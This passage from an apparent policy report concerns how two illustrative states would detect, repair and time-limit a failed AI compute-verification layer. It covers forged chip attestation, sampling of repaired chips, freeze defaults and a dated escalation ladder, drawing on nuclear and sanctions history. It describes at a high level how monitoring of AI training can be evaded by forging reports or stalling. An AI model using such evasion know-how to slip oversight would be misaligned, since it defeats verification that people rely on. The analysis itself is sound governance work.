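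Comparisons can help show whether a party is delaying the repair. If A and B have the same chips and the same patch, and A finishes in 20 days, B should be able to explain why it needs 50. When a boat's signal disappears, the Pacific secretariat checks whether the boat's government is still receiving its positions. If it is, the tracker works and the fault is elsewhere. An outside team could apply B's patch to a few sample chips in its own laboratory. If the patch worked there, B could no longer blame the software.

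The parties can avoid part of this problem by charging for every day of delay whatever the reason, as the emissions rules do, but honest states would then pay too. If the daily charge rises by $1 million each day from the start, a state that genuinely needs 20 days for a repair pays $200 million. With a 15-day grace period, it pays only $12.5 million, but a state B that is stalling and idles 30 per cent of its chips would have reason to delay until day 39 instead of day 24.

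A separate fine for proven stalling would spare honest states, as long as the evidence was good. In the milder freeze, B would gain $278 million by stalling, so a $1 billion fine would deter it only if the chance of being fined were at least 28 per cent. In a full shutdown, B would gain only $37 million, so a 4 per cent chance would be enough. The evidence would probably have to come from whistleblowers or from records such as an order to engineers to slow down.

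Baker and colleagues suggest that states treat obstruction as a sign of a hidden violation. States should do so cautiously, because American officials made a similar inference about Iraq and were wrong. A and B could let a state keep outsiders away from a sensitive system if it offered another adequate test, such as the one on a cleared chip. They would presume a violation only if the state refused that test as well.

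## How a freeze ends: restoration, expiry, renewal and escalation

Penalties and milestones encourage States A and B to repair the failed verification layer, but they also need an agreed way to tell whether the repair has worked and a rule for what happens if it never does. A freeze can end because the layer works again, a time limit runs out, or a party withdraws. Figures and clauses for States A and B are illustrative unless a source is named.

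### Showing that a layer works again

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, has a definition of "operable" that also suits AI. Its *Model Technical Specifications* count a device as operable only if the device and everything it depends on, such as power, cooling and controls, can do their jobs. Attestation depends on the secret key in each chip, the manufacturer's list of genuine keys, and the software that checks signatures. An attacker who copied a key before the patch can keep signing false reports until the manufacturer removes that key from the list, so a patched chip with its old key is not restored.

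Independent engineers could begin the test by trying the original forgery again on repaired chips, then spend two weeks looking for variations that still work. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recommends that tests of AI verification use threat models agreed in advance, independent replication and stated margins of error. If the details would help an attacker, a panel that both sides trust could keep the methods secret and publish the conclusions.

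Next, inspectors check that the repair has reached the whole fleet. They cannot test all two million chips, so they test a random sample. If a share *s* of the chips is still faulty, the chance that *n* randomly chosen chips all pass is (1 − *s*)^*n*. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent are faulty, inspectors need 299 passes and no failures. For a threshold of 0.1 per cent, they need about 3,000 passes and no failures.

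One per cent of A's fleet is 20,000 chips, which would take 116 days to finish a run saved at 8 × 10^26 FLOP. A sample of 299 is therefore enough to begin a restart, as long as spot checks continue. Inspectors have to choose the chips themselves, because A could otherwise show them only patched ones. The sample shows only that the chips carry the patch. If the patch has a flaw, every chip will still pass, so the parties still need the engineers who look for new attacks.

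Inspectors should also test whether the layer catches cheating, because a record of processing only honest reports is little evidence that it does. They could have an operator run a job of known size and try to under-report it, then see whether the checkers notice.

A repaired chip signs accurate records from then on, but none of this verifies the records from the weeks when forgery was possible. For runs already in progress, the parties would have to use the worst-case total described earlier.

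### Who certifies the repair, and what restarts first

Under American reactor rules, who decides when a reactor can restart depends on how serious the failure was. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications*, a plant whose safety equipment fails must shut down or follow approved temporary measures until the equipment meets its standard again, as judged by tests set out in the plant's licence. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut it down and cannot restart it until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives authorisation.

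A and B could make a similar division. Resident inspectors could approve the repair of a broken meter at one site, while the fix for a forgery that affected every chip would need a vote of the technical body. Neither state should certify its own repairs or be able to block the other's indefinitely.

Blocking is a danger because no test is perfect. Daley argues that technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable standards, but political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Some objections will expose real defects, and others will be attempts to end the agreement, presented as engineering requirements. The parties can limit blocking by writing the pass criteria into the treaty before any system fails. Once a repaired system is certified, either state might have five days to object, and would have to supply a test that the system fails. However, a state whose intelligence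 service knows of another vulnerability would have to reveal it to object, and might prefer to keep it secret and exploit it.

Work should restart in order of how much harm a bad repair could do. OpenAI brought back its workloads one at a time in 2026, and a treaty could do the same by site and by size of run:

1. Serving and small clusters that the freeze had restricted restart as soon as a site passes.
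2. Runs with a counted total below 5 × 10^26 FLOP restart at the same time. On 200,000 chips, such a run needs at least 29 days to reach the limit, which leaves time to find a fault in the repair.
3. Technicians install the chips held in sealed crates over the following weeks.
4. Runs above 5 × 10^26 restart after 14 days of clean reports. A run at 8 × 10^26 could cross the limit in under 12 days, so the parties need to trust the repair before it begins.

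It is less obvious whether A should wait for B. If both must finish before either restarts, neither gains a lead, but B can keep A's laboratories idle by working slowly. If each site restarts when it passes, B can't delay A, and A's training takes place under working verification. B could fairly complain that a state with more engineers restarts sooner, but that seems the smaller problem, and A could reduce it by lending B equipment or sharing test results.

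### What happens if nobody acts

Every time limit needs a default, the outcome that takes effect if the parties don't reach an agreement. The default matters because a party that prefers it can get it by waiting.

| Default at the deadline | What follows | Who gains by waiting | Who must act to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | The freeze ends and the ordinary limit of 10^27 FLOP remains | A state that wants to train while verification is weak | The state that wants the freeze to last must win a renewal |
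| Continuation | The freeze stays as it is | A state that benefits from its rival's idleness | The state that wants to train must finish the repair or win a vote |
| Tighter limits | More activities stop | A state with little to lose from the next restriction | The state that would bear the restriction must finish the repair or accept more inspectors |

As with a slow repair, which state gains if the freeze continues depends on what it covers. If tighter limits bind both states whenever either is late, B could delay its own repair to force A's data centres to close. The tighter limits should therefore apply only to the state whose sites have not passed.

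### Release and the nuclear test moratorium

The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61 had a time limit and would lapse unless renewed. In August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to stop American nuclear tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were to open in Geneva. He said the United States could renew the pause year by year if the Soviet Union also refrained from testing and the talks on inspection made progress. Britain joined, and the Soviet Union stopped too after testing twice in the first days of November.

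Eisenhower extended the pause to the end of 1959. The talks had still not settled how to detect underground explosions, so on 29 December he declared that the United States would be free to resume testing after the new year but would give notice first. Khrushchev had said that the Soviet Union would not test unless the Western powers did. For the next 20 months the pause had no fixed term, and only France, which had never joined it, exploded a device.

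The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and did so on 1 September. It carried out dozens of tests that autumn, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, at around 50 megatons. The United States resumed on 15 September with small underground tests. A series on the Soviet scale takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union must have been getting ready while the pause still held.

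The moratorium stopped testing for almost three years without any agreed inspections, but its ending favoured the side that had prepared in secret. Such preparation would be easier with AI, because a laboratory can reload a saved run in hours. A and B could require a state that intends to leave a freeze to give 30 days' notice and keep the seals on its chips until the notice period ends. The notice would not stop a determined government, but broken seals would immediately show the other side that it had left early.

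### Continuation and the SALT limits

The 1972 interim agreement on missile launchers, from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), had a five-year term and expired on 3 October 1977. A few days earlier, the United States and the Soviet Union had each declared that it would keep to the limits while negotiating a successor. They signed that treaty, SALT II, in June 1979, but the US Senate never voted on it.

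Presidents Carter and Reagan kept to the main limits anyway. From 1982, Reagan's policy was not to undercut the agreements as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. His administration later accused the Soviet Union of violations, including deploying a forbidden new type of missile and encrypting data from missile tests. On 27 May 1986, Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits. The country exceeded one of them on 28 November, when the air force put into service its 131st B-52 bomber equipped for cruise missiles. The Soviet Union said it would keep to the limits for the time being.

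Restraint therefore continued for nine years after the legal duty ended. Each government could count the other's silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, and either could abandon its promise without breaking a treaty, so the promise was easy to make. A and B could make the same kind of promise if their freeze expired, but they would be relying on observation after part of it had failed, as the United States and Russia have since New START expired.

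A binding freeze with no end date has the opposite weakness, since one party can keep it going alone. Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, describes the United Nations equivalent as a "reverse veto", a term from the lawyer David Caron. Repealing a Security Council resolution takes a new resolution, which any of the five permanent members can veto. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States could stop the Council from easing sanctions on Iraq this way. The power-off rule in Scher and colleagues' draft has the same problem, because a member of the Executive Council could veto a restart.

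### Iran's stored recordings in 2021

Short renewals let parties avoid choosing between release and an open-ended freeze. In 2021, for example, Iran was about to restrict IAEA inspections under a law meant to pressure the United States into lifting sanctions. On 21 February, two days before the restrictions began, Iran and the agency agreed on a stopgap of up to three months. The agency's cameras would keep running at certain sites, but Iran would hold the recordings. Iran would hand them over if the United States lifted sanctions in time, and said it would erase them otherwise.

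On 24 May the two sides extended the arrangement by one month. It expired on 24 June without a formal renewal, though in September Iran agreed to let inspectors service the cameras and change their memory cards. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 cameras, and the agency never got the full record. In a Security Council debate in September 2025, France's representative said that Iran's restrictions had caused inspectors to lose continuity of knowledge about large parts of the programme, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*.

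Recording now and reading later suits AI because it protects secrets during a dispute and preserves the evidence. The weakness in Iran's case was that it kept the recordings itself and the announced default was to destroy them. A and B could instead store encrypted network and power logs with a neutral custodian and split the key among the two states and the technical body. If the repair missed its deadline, the technical body would gain the right to open the logs. A state with something to hide would then have a reason to finish the repair on time, or to tamper with the logging equipment, so inspectors would have to seal that equipment on day 1.

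### Tighter limits and Iran's snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a mechanism for restoring sanctions automatically. The UN Security Council lifted its earlier sanctions, but its *Resolution 2231* (2015) allowed any state in the deal to notify the Council that it believed another was significantly failing to perform its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it did not, they would return at midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

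If no member proposed a resolution within ten days, the Council's president had to propose one, so members could not avoid a vote by staying silent. The state that gave notice could stop the process by reporting that the parties had resolved the problem. The restored sanctions did not apply retroactively to contracts already signed, provided the business was consistent with the deal.

Galbraith breaks such a clause down into who can trigger it, what standard they must meet, and how long it takes to work. In Iran's case, any participating state could trigger it, the standard was that state's own belief, and the process took 30 days from notice. The deal's dispute procedure could add 35 days before the notice. Supporters of sanctions normally need nine Security Council votes and no veto, but under this clause the supporters of relief needed them, so Britain, France or the United States could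 each bring the sanctions back by voting no.

France, Germany and Britain gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, four Security Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained. A Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal by six months failed by the same vote a week later, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

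Resolution 2231's ten-year term was due to end on 18 October 2025, and the power to restore the sanctions would have expired with it. If no one acted before then, Iran would be released permanently. The Europeans therefore had a reason to start the 30-day process, which would restore the sanctions by default, while they still could. An AI agreement with a fixed term would create the same pressure to act in its final months.

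A and B could also draw on the failed extension when they write renewal terms. The Europeans had offered Iran more time if it restored cooperation with inspectors, dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium and negotiated seriously. Sierra Leone's delegate objected that the Russian and Chinese text lacked "concrete and timebound steps", and Slovenia's wanted precisely defined conditions. A and B could likewise agree that a late state gets extra days only if it makes dated promises that inspectors can check.

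Enforcement has been much weaker than the legal mechanism. Russia insisted there had been no snapback, and Iran called any attempt to revive the sanctions null and void. By August 2026, the dispute had left the Council without agreed committee leaders for eight months, according to Massoud (2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*). In September, Russia and China opposed reviving the committee that oversees the sanctions on Iran (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*).

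The snapback had also authorised a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions, but the Council never approved its members. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension of the panel's mandate, although 11 Council members voted for it. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) adds that the sanctions were still in effect, but inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's stock of enriched uranium since Israel and the United States struck its nuclear sites in June 2025.

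An automatic default can impose a duty without anyone's consent, but someone still has to appoint and pay inspectors and admit them to sites. If a freeze on AI training tightens on day 30, the inspectors who check the new limits should already be in place and have a budget that needs no further vote. Even then, a party may respond to tighter limits by cooperating less. Iran warned in 2015 that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments.

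### How long the parties can wait

The deadlines themselves can come from a calculation of risk. Let *n* be the daily chance of an undetected violation when verification works normally, and *d* the daily chance while a layer is down. Over *t* days, the failure adds roughly (*d* − *n*) × *t* to the chance of a violation, as long as these numbers are small. If *R* is the most extra risk the parties will accept, then

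*t* = *R* / (*d* − *n*)

Suppose, for illustration, that *R* is 1 per cent and *n* is 0.01 per cent. The parties can wait 100 days if a freeze holds *d* to 0.02 per cent, but only about 5 days if there is no freeze and *d* is 0.2 per cent. The result is sensitive to both inputs.

| Daily chance while a layer is down (*d*) | *R* = 0.5% | *R* = 1% | *R* = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 50 days | 100 days | 200 days |
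| 0.05% | 12.5 days | 25 days | 50 days |
| 0.2% | 2.6 days | 5.3 days | 10.5 days |

The two conditions draw on the same 1 per cent risk allowance. If the parties take three days to start the freeze, they use up 0.57 per cent, and the remaining 0.43 per cent allows a freeze of 43 days instead of 100. Each day of delay therefore shortens the possible freeze by 19 days. A second failure in the same year should draw on what is left of the allowance, or the total risk from a series of short freezes could far exceed 1 per cent.

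The formula gives the longest time the parties should stay in a degraded state, but it does not justify lifting the freeze when that time runs out. On day 100 they would have used all the extra risk they were willing to take, and letting training resume with attestation still broken would raise the risk added each day from 0.01 to 0.19 per cent. To stay within *R*, they have to repair or replace the attestation layer, or tighten the limits.

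The formula's inputs are hard to estimate. The daily chance *d* is the chance that a state commits a violation, multiplied by the chance that the remaining layers miss it. If those are 0.1 per cent and 20 per cent during a freeze, *d* is 0.02 per cent. Without a freeze, a state might be more tempted and could hide a violation among lawful runs, so the figures might be 0.4 per cent and 50 per cent, which makes *d* 0.2 per cent. Inspectors can estimate how often they miss violations by holding exercises with planted ones, but no exercise will measure the chance that a rival cheats, which is a judgement about its intentions.

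*R* is a political choice. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union had offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would tolerate rather than the science of detecting explosions, and that year's treaty left out underground tests. A and B could disagree in the same way about whether *R* should be 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. The lower value would cut 100 days to 10.

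A constant daily chance is also a simplification, because a forbidden run does no harm until it is finished. In the earlier example, A had 60,000 serving chips that B could not account for, and those chips could complete a saved run on day 39, so the formula's 100 days would be too long. The time limit should be the shorter of the formula's result and the crossing time for the unaccounted-for chips.

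### How nuclear plants set repair times

Reactor licences contain time limits of this kind. A plant needs emergency diesel generators to power its cooling systems if the electricity grid fails. Under one NRC licence document, the operator has seven days to restore a failed generator and must, within the first 24 hours, either establish that the other generator does not have the same fault or test it. According to the NRC, Vermont Yankee, a plant now closed, allowed the same seven days only if all the cooling systems connected to the working generator were operable.

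If both generators are out, the reactor should run for no more than 2 hours. Another NRC document explains that operators get this time because a sudden shutdown could disturb the grid and cut off the plant's remaining power. The NRC's model rules allow 1 hour to reach the first stage of shutdown, 6 more to reach the second and 30 more to bring the reactor to a cold state. Operators can stop the shutdown partway if they complete the repair.

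Three details would transfer well to AI. One is the check for a shared fault. Another is the first licence's overall limit of 14 days from the moment the plant first falls short, which prevents an operator from stringing together one seven-day repair after another. The third is that, under a draft by the TSTF, an industry task force on these rules, an operator must begin the shutdown procedure immediately when all the monitors needed to detect coolant leaks have failed, even if nobody has shown that there is a leak.

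Repair times can change. The first licence temporarily allowed 14 days while workers cleaned and coated a generator's fuel tank, provided a smaller tank stayed sufficiently full. The NRC also has a guide on using risk estimates to justify changes to repair times. The calculation, which resembles the formula above, multiplies the increase in the chance of core damage by the length of the outage.

The comparison fails because the NRC can order an American plant to close, but no regulator has authority over A and B. Closing a plant also removes most of the danger, whereas switching off A's chips makes B safer only if B can see that they are off.

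### A dated ladder for A and B

A ladder combines these pieces into a series of dates, each with its own default. The ladder below covers an attestation failure in which serving continues and B cannot account for 5 per cent of A's serving chips.

| Day | What should have happened | What follows automatically if it has not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operators have stopped large runs and given inspectors digital fingerprints of the checkpoints | Inspectors go to the site and repair penalties begin |
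| 14 | The technical body has confirmed the failure by vote | The provisional hold lapses and runs resume |
| 30 | At least one site in each state has passed the restoration test | The late state closes serving sites or admits more inspectors until no more than 1 per cent of its serving chips are unaccounted for |
| 60 | Every site has passed | Unrepaired sites power off, unless the state has earned a single extension of 20 days |
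| 80 | Any extension has ended with a successful test | Unrepaired sites power off |
| 120 | The parties have agreed how to replace a layer that nobody can repair | Substitute rules written in advance take effect |

The default changes from release to tighter limits because the evidence becomes stronger. On day 14, the parties may have only one state's suspicion. Once the technical body has confirmed the failure, no party should be able to regain the freedom to train just by waiting.

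Day 30 comes before day 39, when A's unaccounted chips could finish the saved run. If A reduces the number of those chips from 60,000 to 12,000 on day 30, the run could not reach the limit until about day 73. The ladder also stays within the risk allowance. One day without a freeze and 59 days with one add 0.78 per cent to the risk, and the extension brings the total to 0.98 per cent.

A state that refuses to take one of these steps has broken the agreement, and the response should also escalate in stages. Daley suggests enhanced inspection and the suspension of market access. If those failed, the other state could leave the freeze after giving 30 days' notice, but the limit of 10^27 FLOP would still apply to it. This gives the refusing state something to lose without making a dispute over repairs a reason for sabotage or force.

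Stalling gains B little after A's first site passes, because A restarts site by site. B's position gets worse on day 30 and again on day 60, when its unrepaired sites power off. B's best remaining tactic is to dispute A's repairs. If B could object separately at each of 20 sites, and the technical body spent five days on each objection in turn, the process would take 100 days. The clause should therefore allow only one objection to each method of repair. The ladder does not address undeclared sites, which intelligence agencies would still have to find.

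**If B is honest but slow**, the extension lets it keep its chips running while its remaining sites are checked. Suppose half of B's sites pass by day 60 and late parts hold up the rest until day 75. Without an extension, B would power off 500,000 chips for 15 days at a cost of about $160 million. Letting B keep them running is safe, because B has half as many chips as A, and the 1 per cent that A could not account for would need until well after day 200 to finish a saved run. If A were the slow state, day 73 would fall inside the extension. A would have to reduce its unaccounted chips to about 7,000 from day 60 in return for the extra time.

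A state would get the extension only if it had met its earlier milestones and offered dated steps for the rest. Some honest states will fail that test through bad luck and be denied the extension. But if the technical body could instead excuse any delay it found reasonable, a stalling state could exploit that with a plausible explanation.

**If nobody can repair the flaw**, negotiators should start on the replacement as soon as the technical body finds this, because waiting 120 days would waste time and money. The substitute rules could take effect early if both states agree. These rules might allow large runs only at a few sites with resident inspectors and network taps, and count every chip there as working at full speed. Elsewhere, operators would have to keep training clusters below 1,000 chips, with seals on the links between clusters.

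If the chips run at 40 per cent of top speed, a model that uses the whole allowance gets only 4 × 10^26 FLOP of training. The rules therefore work as a lower limit that both states could accept for years, though A may resent the loss more because it has more chips to use. Both states must also find the rules less attractive than a working system, or one of them would have a reason to declare a repairable flaw hopeless.

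A could leave the freeze by replacing its chips. Once a manufacturer delivered a corrected design, new chips with sound attestation could train under the ordinary rules as soon as inspectors had tested them. If A installed 100,000 a month, it would need eight months to replace the 800,000 chips it had used for training, plus the time the redesign took.
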